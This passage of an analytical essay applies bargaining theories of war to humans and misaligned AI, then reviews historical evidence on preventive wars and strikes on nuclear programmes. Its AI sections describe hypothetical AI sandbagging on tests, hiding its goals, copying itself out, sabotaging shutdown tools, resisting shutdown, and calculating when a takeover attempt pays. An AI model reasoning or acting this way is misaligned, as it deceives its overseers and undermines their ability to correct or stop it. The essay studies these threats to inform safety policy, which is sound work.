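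That conclusion seems too strong. Every concession in Fearon's model shifts power by a limited amount, and State 2 makes them anyway. Agreement fails when a shift is too large compared with what peace saves. Goldstein's concern about sudden jumps in AI capability is a better reason for doubt. If a modest amount of extra training could produce an unexpected and dangerous ability, humans would face State 2's problem at the river without knowing exactly how much training would cause the jump.

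Three kinds of restriction might make a grant safer:

- **Limits.** Humans could let an AI improve only at tasks that add little to its power. This keeps b low, but only if the skills do not carry over. An AI that becomes better at writing software for a hospital may also become better at breaking into computers.
- **Inspection.** Humans could allow a small improvement, test the result, and then decide whether to allow another. If they could see every improvement, the logic of Debs and Monteiro's argument would apply, and the AI would gain little by breaking the agreement. Goldstein himself argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure, however, and a misaligned AI could deliberately do badly on the tests.
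- **Reversal.** Developers could keep the earlier version of a model and restore it if the new one seemed dangerous. An AI would value such a grant less, because it would have to trust humans not to take the improvement back without cause. Humans would be safe only while they could still carry out the reversal. An improvement that let the AI copy itself to outside computers would end that.

These restrictions help most when small changes have small, visible effects. They don't solve the hardest case, in which a single improvement gives the AI a large advantage and also lets it escape the inspections.

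The other dispute is over the off-switch, the ability of humans to shut an AI down. Goldstein calls compromise over it unusually difficult, a weaker claim than he makes about self-improvement. Accepting a switch would weaken an AI that already operated outside human control and expose it to the risk of further human demands. Where developers already have the switch, as they do with a model running on their own computers, they would be the ones making the concession.

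The sides can bargain over how an off switch is used, even though the switch itself looks indivisible. Developers could promise to store a model instead of deleting it, or to hear its objections before shutting it down. Neither promise makes the AI more likely to win a conflict. The promises may matter little to an AI that wants to change the world now, since a stored model cannot act.

Giving up the off switch would also weaken other agreements. In Debs and Monteiro's argument, arming that a rival can see leads to peace because the rival can attack in response. Humans who could watch an AI improve itself but could no longer stop it would have no such threat. So it would be risky to offer the AI freedom from shutdown in return for a promise to limit its self-improvement.

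### Paying an AI without strengthening it

The same concern applies to deals in which humans pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. Redwood Research's taxonomy of barriers to deals compares payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they give it. Payments that score high on both are the most likely to help an AI take over. The table ranks some possible payments by the power they would give an AI, from most to least.

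| Payment | Freedom to spend | Lasting influence | What the AI gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of action, such as running without monitoring | High | High | Little |
| Its own computing power | High | High | Little |
| Money in an account it controls | High | Moderate to high | Some security, since humans could seize the account |
| Money that trustees spend on causes it chooses | Low | Moderate | Control over how and when the money is spent |
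| Shares or a trust fund that it can use only years later | Low until release | High after release | Any use of the money now, and certainty that it will come |
| Something it uses up at once, such as a task it prefers | Varies | Low | Any influence over the future |

Freedom of action is the most dangerous concession because it can strengthen the AI's position immediately. An unmonitored AI could copy itself or sabotage the tools humans would use to stop it. Computing power is nearly as dangerous, since the AI could use it to run more copies of itself or develop a better model. Money takes longer to turn into power because the AI must find willing sellers, but a large sum could buy computing power or human help.

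In Fearon's terms, these payments resemble territory with a high b, since each one makes the next demand harder to refuse. Splitting a large payment into small instalments would reduce the danger of a sudden jump in the AI's power, but the AI could still gain strength by saving them. A payment that cannot buy power is closer to the first row of the earlier table, where b is 0. Humans can be generous with it because it does not improve the AI's position in later talks.

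An AI has good reasons to prefer the forms of concession that are riskier for humans. It can put money or computing power towards almost any goal, while a restricted payment is useful only if the permitted uses include something it wants. If payment is deferred, humans may break their promise, or the AI may no longer be running when the money is due. If the AI values a restricted payment at half as much as unrestricted money, humans have to offer twice as much.

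Concessions that the AI uses up quickly avoid much of this problem. The AI can check that it has received them, and humans can't take them back. They suit an AI that mainly wants something immediate and easy to provide, such as a high score in training, but they offer little to an AI whose goals concern the distant future, which is the kind most likely to want power.

For that kind of AI, a deferred payment may be the best compromise, but it only delays the power shift until the humans release the money. If the sum is large, the deal is safe only if the humans have by then become better at checking the AI's intentions and at resisting it if they misjudge them.

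## How far does the argument apply to AI that grows more capable with each generation?

Even if humans never gave an AI anything it could turn into power, the balance of power would still shift, because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Goldstein's argument about war between humans and AI rests largely on this growth in capability. He expects it to be large, fast and partly unpredictable, and concludes that humans cannot trust AI systems to keep a bargain made today.

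### Why the shift might be large and fast

Goldstein's argument begins with scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as developers train it with more data and computing power. Researchers measure this improvement by the model's loss, roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about the same proportion, so if a tenfold increase cuts it by 10%, a hundredfold increase cuts it by 19%. The pattern has held over many orders of magnitude, and Goldstein expects companies to keep paying for larger models because better ones earn more.

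The power shift in this part of the argument is fairly mild. Both sides can foresee it, and each further equal percentage gain takes ten times as much computing power as the last.

Sudden gains in ability are more troubling than gradual ones. Goldstein cites work from 2022 in which models trained with enough computing power could do tasks that smaller models could not do at all. He connects this to Fearon's result that rational sides can often reach a bargain when power shifts gradually but may fail to when the shift is sudden.

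Some of these jumps may come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 95% it does so 60% of the time, so a smooth improvement in skill produces a jump in the score. But a takeover attempt would also be a long chain of steps in which one mistake could expose the AI, so its chance of success could jump in the same way.

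Goldstein's remaining reason is that AI can help improve AI. Each improvement could speed up the next, and capabilities might then grow exponentially. How soon this happens depends on how much of the research AI takes over. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only a third faster. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and 90% to make it ten times as fast. AI could therefore do a visible share of the research for years without changing the pace much, and the pace could then rise steeply as the last human tasks disappeared.

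Redwood Research places the danger at about the same point. In its paper on early schemers, it guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can do all of a company's AI research. Such an AI would probably be better at planning a takeover, and it would gain power and escape oversight by doing the research.

The speed of a power shift matters separately from its size. Goldstein draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift leaves the declining state less time to build up its strength, find allies or come to terms with its rival.

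### Capability is not the chance of winning

In the bargaining model, power is the chance of winning a fight, which nobody measures for AI. The usual measures are test scores, the length of the tasks a model can finish, and the share of a company's research that it does. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to turn a percentage of correct answers into a percentage chance of victory. A conflict with AI might depend on control of data and networks, where there is little past experience to judge by.

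A model's chance of prevailing against humans also depends on its access and how closely it is monitored. It may have almost no chance under close monitoring on its developer's computers, but it might have a realistic chance with unmonitored access to the company's systems. A company that relaxes its monitoring therefore shifts power toward the model without making it more capable. Tightening monitoring may let the company hold the balance of power steady for a while as capability grows.

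How often the two sides can revise their terms also matters, because Powell's condition concerns the change within one round. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's chance of winning rises by 40 percentage points over four years and that war would destroy a fifth of the value. If the sides can renegotiate with each new generation of models, every six months, the average rise is 5 points a round, well below the 25 points that would rule out any credible bargain between very patient sides. But if a single generation brings 30 of the 40 points, no credible offer can keep the peace. Even a shift that stays below the limit can lead to war if it goes on for long enough.

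Mohseni gives another reason not to treat capability as power. In Mohseni's model, leverage protects humans from an AI that doesn't care about them, and part of that leverage is the AI's need for human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that humans need only a quarter of them to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose also that a quarter is enough to keep human workers and infrastructure going. An AI that could produce 60% as much without humans as with them would give up as much as 40% of the resources to keep them working, so humans could be better off than before AI. Once the AI could produce 80% as much without them, it would give up at most 20%, and humans would be worse off than if AI had never existed.

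Within this model, a rise in capability does not change the result unless the AI also becomes less dependent on humans. Humans also have leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails, but the same damage matters less to an AI that produces more. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI improves. That seems likely, though the paper allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI might continue to depend on them.

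### Two shifts at once

AI systems as a group gain power relative to humans with each generation, but a single model does not, because its abilities are largely fixed when its training ends. Its developers acquire better tools for detecting its misbehavior, including newer models. They may also withdraw it or retrain it, which could change its goals.

| Relationship | Declining side | What it could do early | What it risks by waiting |
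|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and AI systems as a group | Humans | Shut down or retrain models, or not build the next one | Worse terms later, and eventually no means of resisting |
| One model and its developers | The model | Escape, sabotage its work or try to seize control | Retraining or withdrawal |
| One model and its successors | The model | Sabotage their training, or help humans to detect their misalignment | A future shaped by their goals |

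Humans and the current AI model could both be losing relative power and have reason to act quickly, because each faces a stronger model that does not exist yet.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) shows how a risk of shutdown could push an AI towards confrontation. In its model, the AI earns a reward of 1 for each period it keeps running, but humans may permanently shut it down in any period. The AI can instead take a one-off loss of reward to seize control, after which nobody can stop it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth about 50 to the AI. Seizing control is worth 99 minus the one-off loss, so the AI gains from confrontation unless that loss is above about 49.

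If humans could promise never to shut the AI down, cooperation would be worth 100 and the AI would have no reason to confront them. But humans cannot easily bind themselves to that promise. If the AI must give up 10 to seize control, it prefers to do so once the chance of shutdown exceeds about 0.12% per period.

Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by confrontation, because humans who foresee the danger will shut it down first. The model leaves out payments that might persuade the AI not to attempt a takeover, and it assumes that a takeover always succeeds. The second assumption matters a great deal for weak AIs. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing and trying has no other downside, an AI facing a 1% risk of shutdown per period needs about a 51% chance of success before it will try. With a 10% chance of success, it will try only if the risk of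 shutdown is above about 9% per period.

A model that expects its developers to replace it soon might well face a risk of that size. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a model may attempt a takeover before it is ready. It has to weigh how fast its chances are improving against how fast training is likely to change its goals. Suppose its chance of success is 2% now and would be 10% after more training, but it has only a one in ten chance of keeping its goals until then. Waiting gives it a 1% chance of succeeding with its current goals, so if those are its only options it should try now, even though it will almost certainly fail. The essay suggests that the first attempt could therefore come from a weaker AI than people expect, and be easier to defeat.

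One reader of the essay objected that an agent much weaker than the rest of the world has better options than a doomed attack, such as trading, asking for legal rights, or arguing publicly for its values in the hope that the arguments outlast it. Another expected that early systems would not weigh the choice very rationally, so some would break out too soon and others would wait too long. A third thought AI systems were unlikely to have fixed goals that they would want to protect from training.

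A model may also care too little about the distant future to scheme. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes a model that wants to make paperclips but also values following its curiosity. To keep a small chance of making vast numbers of paperclips later, it would have to hide its goals and follow its curiosity less now, and it might not think this worthwhile. The incentive to take over is strongest for models whose goals benefit from very large amounts of power.

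For models that do care about the future, the choice between attacking now and waiting depends largely on what their successors will want. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of taking over now and a later model will have a 30% chance. If the earlier model thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that the later one will share its goals, it does better to hide and wait than to attack.

Redwood Research thinks two misaligned models are unlikely to share goals if training could have produced any of a wide range of them. Shared goals are close to impossible if each model cares mainly about itself. Developers could make them even less likely by changing the training data between generations. An early model that didn't share its successor's goals would have little to gain from the successor's victory, unless it could somehow bind the successor to reward it.

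### What "attacking now" means for humans

Developers can attack an AI without a war by shutting a model down, retraining it or deciding not to build the next one. As long as the model runs only on their own computers and has no realistic way to resist, their main loss is a useful product.

A bargain is harder to reach when a fight would destroy little, because the two sides save less by avoiding it. If a fight would destroy a fiftieth of the value instead of a fifth, the shift in power needed to meet Powell's condition falls from 25 percentage points in one round to just over 2. Humans who knew that a weak model was misaligned would have little reason to offer it anything, except that it may know or be able to do something they want.

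A company that shuts down its model may still lose customers and its lead over competitors, while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding a takeover. Developers may therefore hesitate to shut down a model even when humanity as a whole would gain, unless they can agree to slow down together. Shutdown also becomes more disruptive as hospitals, banks and governments come to rely on AI.

When a developer loses little by shutting down a model, a scheming AI has a strong reason to hide. Suppose the developer gains 1 from keeping an aligned model and loses 20 on average from keeping a misaligned one. It should then withdraw any model it thinks has more than a 1 in 21 chance (just under 5%) of being misaligned. A schemer that reveals itself raises the developer's estimate to 100% and gets withdrawn, but one that behaves well on every test may keep the estimate low enough to stay in use.

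Debs and Monteiro's argument about states that arm in secret also applies here. However, a rival state looks for a weapons programme, whereas developers look for a misaligned goal, which is harder to find. Even when developers find no evidence of one, they may be too suspicious to keep the model. In the example, a developer that put the chance of misalignment at 10% would withdraw every model with that estimate, although nine out of ten were harmless.

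### Human promises

A deal could give a misaligned model a reason to come forward, but only if it believes that humans will keep their promises. Humans are in the stronger position when they make the promise, since they control the model's memory, what information it receives and whether it runs. They also get what they want early, for example when the model shows them how it is misaligned. They may not have to keep their promise until years later, after they have replaced the model and it has nothing left to withhold.

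Humans are therefore gaining power relative to any single model, and their promise of future generosity to it has the weakness that Fearon found in a rising state's promise of restraint. But humans may be losing power relative to AI systems as a group. By the time the promise comes due, the people who made it may no longer control the resources they promised.

Even opening a negotiation is riskier for the AI than for humans. Redwood Research notes that humans can learn private information from the conversation, while the AI will by default forget it took place. Researchers have proposed several ways to make human promises easier to believe.

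The foundation in Redwood Research's proposal is only as reliable as its trustees. The law should bind them to serving the AI's interests as firmly as it can, but courts are not set up for AI clients, so the trustees would also need to care about the mission. They and the AI could donate the money, invest it for later, or buy computing power for the AI to work out what it values. A well-known foundation might gain credibility because it would appear in later models' training data. The company could no longer keep the money by doing nothing, though a government could still change the law.

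**Honesty policies.** An AI also has to believe that an offer is real. Developers often test models in invented situations, and a model offered money for a confession might reasonably suspect another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes three policies:

- Companies would not fake the kinds of situation in which they might want to make a real deal, such as paying a model to reveal its goals. They could still test it with fake opportunities to seize power.
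- They would choose a particular piece of text, an "honesty string", and promise never to lie to a model when it appears. They would normally filter it out of outside users' messages so that nobody else could exploit the model's trust.
- They would compensate a model that harmed its own interests by helping humans, especially if humans had deceived it. They would keep a copy of the model so that later investigators could work out what it was owed.

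These policies would restrict some useful tests. Safety testers sometimes need to try every plausible lie on a model, including fake deals, and a model that expects this has no reason to trust a real offer. *Being honest with AIs* accepts that companies may have to choose, for each model, between testing it fully and being able to negotiate with it.

Past experiments have not always met the proposed standard. In one study of "sleeper agents", models trained to hide harmful behaviour, researchers put a model in a situation much like a negotiation and did not follow through even when it confessed. The experimenters who offered Claude 3 Opus a deal kept their main commitments, but their original prompt included false statements about how Anthropic trained its models. In such cases, *Being honest with AIs* suggests telling the model that these commitments are real, though other information may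 be false.

Redwood Research recommends paying a model at once when it can immediately show that it behaves better because of a deal. Quick payment builds a record of kept promises and leaves humans little time to go back on their word, but it suits only cooperation that humans can check quickly. They may not be able to tell for years whether a model has done months of safety research honestly.

For some kinds of work, Redwood Research relies on delayed payment, which gives the AI a stake in a future where humans remain in control. This stake can keep both sides to a deal, but only while the AI values it more than its chance of taking over.

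### Why the offer may come too late

Early models give up little by accepting a deal, but Redwood Research expects a powerful AI that always wants more resources to ignore the offer and try to take over. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks there is an even chance that humans will keep their word. If it has a 1% chance of taking over, humans have to promise it a little more than 2% of all resources. At a 20% chance they have to promise more than 40%, and at 50% no promise is large enough. Greater trust lowers the share the AI would demand, but with a 50% chance of takeover and 90% confidence in humans, it would still want about 56%. These figures leave out the value that a fight would destroy, which would lower the AI's demands somewhat.

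*Being honest with AIs* illustrates the limits of compensation with an AI that gives up an 80% chance of taking over the world. No company could give it anything close to 80% of all future resources in return. The essay advises companies to be honest with their models about such limits.

Making deals with a strong AI could still be worthwhile if it cares much more about getting a modest share than about getting everything. Redwood Research thinks such deals might work even with a model that has a substantial chance of taking over, though developers may not know in advance whether a model has these preferences.

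Deals with weak models could still reduce the danger from strong ones, as in the story of CoCo-Q. If humans offered an early model something in return for a confession, their offer would compete with whatever the model hoped to gain from a later AI's victory. Redwood Research compares the model to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope that the conquering army will reward them. Humans have an advantage over the later AI because they can negotiate with the model now, before the later AI exists.

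## Do wars follow expected shifts in power?

The models show that rational leaders could go to war because they expect power to shift. It is hard to tell how often leaders have done so, because the theory concerns what they expected and historical records mostly show what happened.

### Why the claim is hard to test

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. American intelligence agencies had thought a test most likely by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. A researcher who looked only at actual changes in strength would wrongly conclude that American leaders in 1948 expected an enormous shift within a year and did nothing about it. In 2003, American leaders said they feared an Iraqi nuclear bomb, and the United States invaded. Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme, so the same researcher would find a war without a shift in power.

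A list of power shifts that took place also omits those that were prevented. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. Some states may never start a weapons programme because they expect an attack, which is the peaceful outcome in Debs and Monteiro's argument.

A common kind of test compares pairs of states year by year. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets up a test of whether later shifts in the balance of power between two states go with a higher chance of a militarized dispute, which can be anything from a threat of force to a war. The test uses the later shift as a proxy for the one that leaders expected, and a poor proxy can hide a real effect. Suppose war breaks out in 1% of ordinary years and in 5% of years when one side expects to fall far behind. If only one in five of the cases that a researcher labels as expected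 shifts is genuine, the rate of war among them will be 1.8%, which is less than double the ordinary rate rather than five times it.

### What the statistical tests find

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, noted that nobody had yet tested the argument statistically across wars in general. He measured the preventive motive and found that it was often present when states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. A historian who studies only wars could easily miss this. If leaders worry about decline before 60% of wars, the worry looks like a cause, but it explains little if they also worry in 60% of peaceful years.

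Bell and Johnson tried to measure expectations more directly in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, and used the forecasts instead of the power that researchers later observed. When the forecast gave a state a better chance of winning a future war, its rival became more likely to start a war against it, as Fearon's argument predicts.

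The later result deserves more weight than Lemke's because its measure is closer to what the theory is about. But a forecast made from data can still differ from what leaders believed. In 1948, for example, a forecast that accounted for the Soviet spies would have differed from what American officials believed. The probability of war can also rise and still be low, as it would if the yearly risk between two hostile states doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

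*War Is in the Error Term* (1999), by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, gives a more general reason to expect weak results. Leaders can see most of what a statistician can see, and they adjust their demands to it. A weaker state offers more, its rival accepts, and peace continues. Wars then come from whatever leaders could not see, which the statistician cannot see either. This argument is strong for wars caused by private information but applies less well to commitment problems, in which both sides see the shift coming and still cannot find terms that would hold. If Powell is right, very large and fast shifts should measurably raise the risk of war, while gradual ones, which leaders can bargain around, may have little effect. A test that mixes the two could find no consistent effect even if the theory is correct.

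Preemptive wars, which begin from fear of an imminent attack, seem to be very rare. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) counts only three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Their rarity supports Fearon's doubt that the advantage of striking first often causes wars on its own. The First World War and the Six-Day War may also have had preventive motives.

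Alex Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) applies the theory to how long and destructive wars are. Two states fighting over a province can settle once the fighting has shown who is stronger. A state that fights because it fears its rival's growth has less reason to settle then, since the rival would keep growing afterward, so it has to conquer or disarm the rival. Weisiger argues that such commitment problems lie behind the longest and deadliest wars, including the Second World War in Europe. He compares wars only with each other, so his work cannot show how often an expected shift in power leads to war. But if he is right, preventive wars could be uncommon and still account for a large share of war deaths.

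### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons offer a better test than economic growth because they greatly change the balance of power, and rivals often learn of a programme before the weapons exist. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reviews the cases in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. States without nuclear weapons have had their nuclear facilities attacked more than a dozen times since 1941, many of them during wars that had begun for other reasons. Most of the cases below arose outside a war.

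| Date | State considering an attack | Programme | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | United States | China | The US held back, partly over military costs, and China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | Egypt planned to destroy the Dimona site but did not attack it |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | Israel destroyed the Osiraq reactor |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | India considered raids on the Kahuta enrichment plant and called one off at the last minute |
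| 1994 | United States | North Korea | A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for a time |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | Israel heavily damaged a reactor that was not yet running |

Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor in Iraq fits the idea of preventive war unusually well. Israel had approached Iran about joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites as early as 1977. Iran was not interested then, but its jets did minor damage to Osiraq in 1980, days after Iraq invaded. Israel destroyed the reactor the following year. Prime Minister Menachem Begin justified the attack afterwards by what Iraq would be able to do later, saying that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. Iraq was not close to having a weapon at the time, and the reactor, which France had supplied, was under international inspection.

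The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. It did not start a war between the two countries or end Iraq's nuclear ambitions. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities but missed others, partly because it did not know where they were or that they existed.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled data on every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. They found that an attack was more likely if the two states had fought before, if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. This implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is probably positive but its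 size is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 by rerunning the original data and code, which confirms the arithmetic but adds no new cases.

These findings qualify the shifting-power argument. An Algerian bomb would also have shifted power away from Israel, and Algeria may have wanted one, but Israel did not attack. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the fact that the two countries had not fought a major war. In the bargaining model, a state with little in dispute with a rising rival has little to lose from its rise. The study is also better evidence about which programmes draw attacks than about how much a nuclear programme adds to the risk of war, because a state without nuclear facilities cannot have them bombed.

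Fuhrmann and Kreps also conclude that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attackers. Fuhrmann is less categorical in his chapter. He thinks military costs helped restrain the United States from attacking China and North Korea, and that India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because officials feared condemnation. Part of the reason for the difference may be that Fuhrmann and Kreps count serious plans together with actual strikes. India's cancelled raid would then count as a case of targeting, even if the expected costs stopped it.

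Many states see the spread of nuclear weapons as a serious threat, but few have responded with preventive attacks. Bélanger (2018) makes this point in a doctoral thesis about the United States, which has taken the threat seriously but has not often attacked nuclear facilities to prevent it. Fuhrmann left open whether Israel or the United States would attack Iran. Both did so in June 2025, a prominent case, but many other programmes went ahead without an attack.

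The leaders who considered attacking may also have overestimated the danger. *How Nuclear Proliferation Causes Conflict*, a 2016 article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, argues that leaders of new nuclear states have tended towards conventional aggression, but that experience with the weapons moderates them. If so, the later peace may be less bad for a declining side than it fears.

*Unfair Fights*, a study of rivals seeking nuclear weapons, finds that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a weak state that is expected to rise. It does not find the risk especially high as the two approach parity, which power transition theory treats as the dangerous moment. One reason is that a dominant state may expect to win with few losses while its rival is still weak.

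### Why a state might wait

If an expected loss of power is a reason to fight, why did the United States let the Soviet Union build the bomb? Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, answer with a model in which one state has a new weapon and its rival has some chance of acquiring it in each round, so nobody knows when the shift will come.

Suppose the armed state has a 90% chance of winning a war now and would have a 50% chance once its rival had the weapon. A war would deprive each side of a tenth of a pie in every round from then on, and the discount factor is 0.9. Fighting now is worth (0.9 − 0.1) × 10 = 8 pies to the armed state. If it waits, it can take the whole pie this round, because its rival would get nothing from a war. Its position will then be worth 6 if the rival acquires the weapon and 8 if not, since it can still fight. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7.9 = 8.11 if the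 rival has a 5% chance of success, and 7.84 if the chance is 20%. The armed state should therefore wait as long as its rival's chance of success is below about 11% a round, even though it knows the rival will probably get the weapon eventually.

American estimates put the chance of a Soviet atomic bomb before 1950 quite low. In the model, the United States could therefore sensibly postpone both preventive war and the expense of preparing for it. The Soviet Union hid its progress and, with the help of its spies, succeeded earlier than expected. The United States began a large military build-up only after the Soviet test.

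Historians have offered other explanations for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. It had sent most of its army home after 1945 and had too few bombs to be sure of victory. Bas and Coe reply that it could have rearmed earlier, since the later build-up took only two years. Others point to moral objections. *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*, from the Carnegie Council, recalls that Truman publicly called preventive wars "weapons of dictators", and a major policy paper of 1950 said that many Americans would find the idea repugnant. But a private note Truman wrote in June 1946 included the words "drop one on Stalin". The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *Preventive War and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007) that preventive thinking was much more common among American leaders than scholars had assumed. Bas and Coe accept that their model cannot show which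 explanation is right. The episode is compatible with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the high costs of war or moral objections could also explain why the United States did not attack.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) extends the idea to a state that cannot fully observe a rival's nuclear programme and plans to attack when success seems close. The rival may succeed by surprise, or the watching state may attack by mistake. Bas and Coe report that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain how most encounters between such states turned out. This is better evidence than a single case because it concerns the timing that the theory predicts. The model also implies that better monitoring, or delays to a programme, may encourage a state to seek the bomb.

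Waiting to attack makes no sense when the shift in power looks close. Bas and Coe give the example of the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. Tribes in the north got muskets from European traders first and attacked tribes to the south that had none. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the native population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes attacked because they knew European ships would soon bring muskets to others, ending their advantage.

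Opportunity could also explain the attacks. Muskets made it easier to fight an enemy without them, and potatoes, another European import, fed warriors on long raids. The expected spread of muskets helps explain why the armed tribes did not settle for tribute under threat of war. But Bas and Coe attribute that expectation to the tribes without quoting any tribal leaders.

In Bas and Coe's model, war can also break out before either side has the weapon. In Fearon's model, the declining side fears only the peace it would face after power shifts. But when either side might get a weapon first, each may fear that the other will get it and then attack to protect its monopoly. Bas and Coe suggest that Egypt's fear of Israel's nuclear programme contributed to the Six-Day War in this way, though they acknowledge that this reading is controversial.

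### Germany in 1914

Before the First World War, German leaders expected Russia to complete a large expansion of its army by about 1917. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a preventive war while Germany could still win. Jagow wrote this after the war, when he had reasons to shift blame, but other evidence also shows that Moltke feared Russia's growth.

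Germany's fear of Russia's growing power does not by itself explain the First World War. Moltke had already argued in December 1912 that war should come soon, but Germany stayed at peace until the 1914 crisis over Serbia led it to act on that fear. Reiter classifies the war as preemptive, which points to another pressure, the fear in the final days that the other side would mobilize first.

Germany's attack also brought Britain into the war. According to an opinion article on the History News Network, it persuaded undecided people in Britain that Germany was aggressive and had to be stopped. The two-sided model leaves out this kind of reaction. A state that compares its army only with its rival's can overestimate what it would gain by fighting now, because attacking may bring in new enemies.

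Jonathan Kirshner's *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000) disputes Fearon's assumption that rational leaders with the same information would agree about the odds of victory. Kirshner argues that experts often disagree about complicated events even when they have the same facts, as forecasters do about elections or sports. Two governments could therefore both be rational, hide nothing, and still both expect to win. This weakens any attempt to identify commitment problems by ruling out other causes. Powell inferred from Britain's behaviour in 1939 that some wars have a cause other than poor information. On Kirshner's view, a better understanding of Hitler's aims would still have left room for disagreement about who would win. Moltke's reported argument is harder to explain this way, because it relied on a change in the odds that he expected everyone to see.

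### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their argument about secret arming to the American invasion of Iraq. In their account, the United States could not rule out an Iraqi weapons programme, and the attacks of September 2001 made its leaders less willing to tolerate that uncertainty. The invasion rested on a factual mistake, but a rational government could have made it.

The damage a state expects from war affects how much doubt it will tolerate before attacking. In the earlier example of secret arming, the stronger side attacked once it put the chance that its rival had armed above about 56%. If war would destroy a tenth of the value instead of a fifth, that threshold falls to about 25%. A state that expects an easy victory will attack on weaker evidence, and more of its targets will turn out not to have armed.

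The political scientist David Lake, in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), thinks this kind of explanation leaves out too much. The American government gave little thought to what it would cost to govern Iraq after winning. Saddam Hussein was bargaining with several audiences at once and left some ambiguity about his weapons partly because he feared Iran. Lake also argues that both governments misread or ignored evidence in ways that a model of rational bargaining cannot explain.

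Debs and Monteiro's model can accommodate the first two points by treating them as an underestimate of the cost of war and a reason for uncertainty about Iraq's weapons, but the third is more damaging. International inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. A rational government in the model would have lowered its estimate of the danger after that report and might have waited. Fear of a future shift helps to explain why American leaders considered war, but not why the new evidence changed their minds so little.

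### Weak, rising states that start wars

In the models of Fearon and Powell, a rising side does not want to fight, because its position will improve if it waits. Germany and Japan seem to contradict this, since both were gaining strength before the Second World War and both attacked powers with greater resources. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) explains such wars by a stronger state's control over trade and raw materials. The stronger state cannot credibly promise not to use that control to take much of what the weaker state produces, so the weaker state invests too little and both lose the wealth that more investment would have created.

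In a simple numerical example, a weaker state that invests I produces 2√I. If it could keep everything, it would invest 1 and produce 2, for a gain of 1. Under peaceful bargaining, it keeps only a share of each extra unit equal to its chance of winning a war, so it invests less. The last column shows when war follows in the two-period version of the model, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Weaker state's chance of winning in the next period | Investment | Output | Gain after the cost of investment | War if the two sides' combined cost per period is below |
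|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The weaker a state is, the more wealth peace wastes, and the more a war can cost and still be better than peace. Growth reduces the problem but may come too late. A state whose chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.5 will still end up at war if the combined cost is below 0.12. Monteiro and Debs conclude that an imbalance of power causes the war in this case, and that no shift in power is needed.

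A defender of the shifting-power account could reply that Japan was declining relative to the United States in 1941. The United States had cut off its oil and was rearming, so Japanese leaders expected their chances in a war to get worse each month. Monteiro and Debs object that such arguments don't explain the expected decline, and their model supplies a reason for it. The two accounts can therefore describe the same war. Both rest on a commitment problem, but the standard argument says nobody can trust the rising side's promise of restraint, while Monteiro and Debs locate the problem in the stronger side's promise.

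### How much confidence the evidence earns

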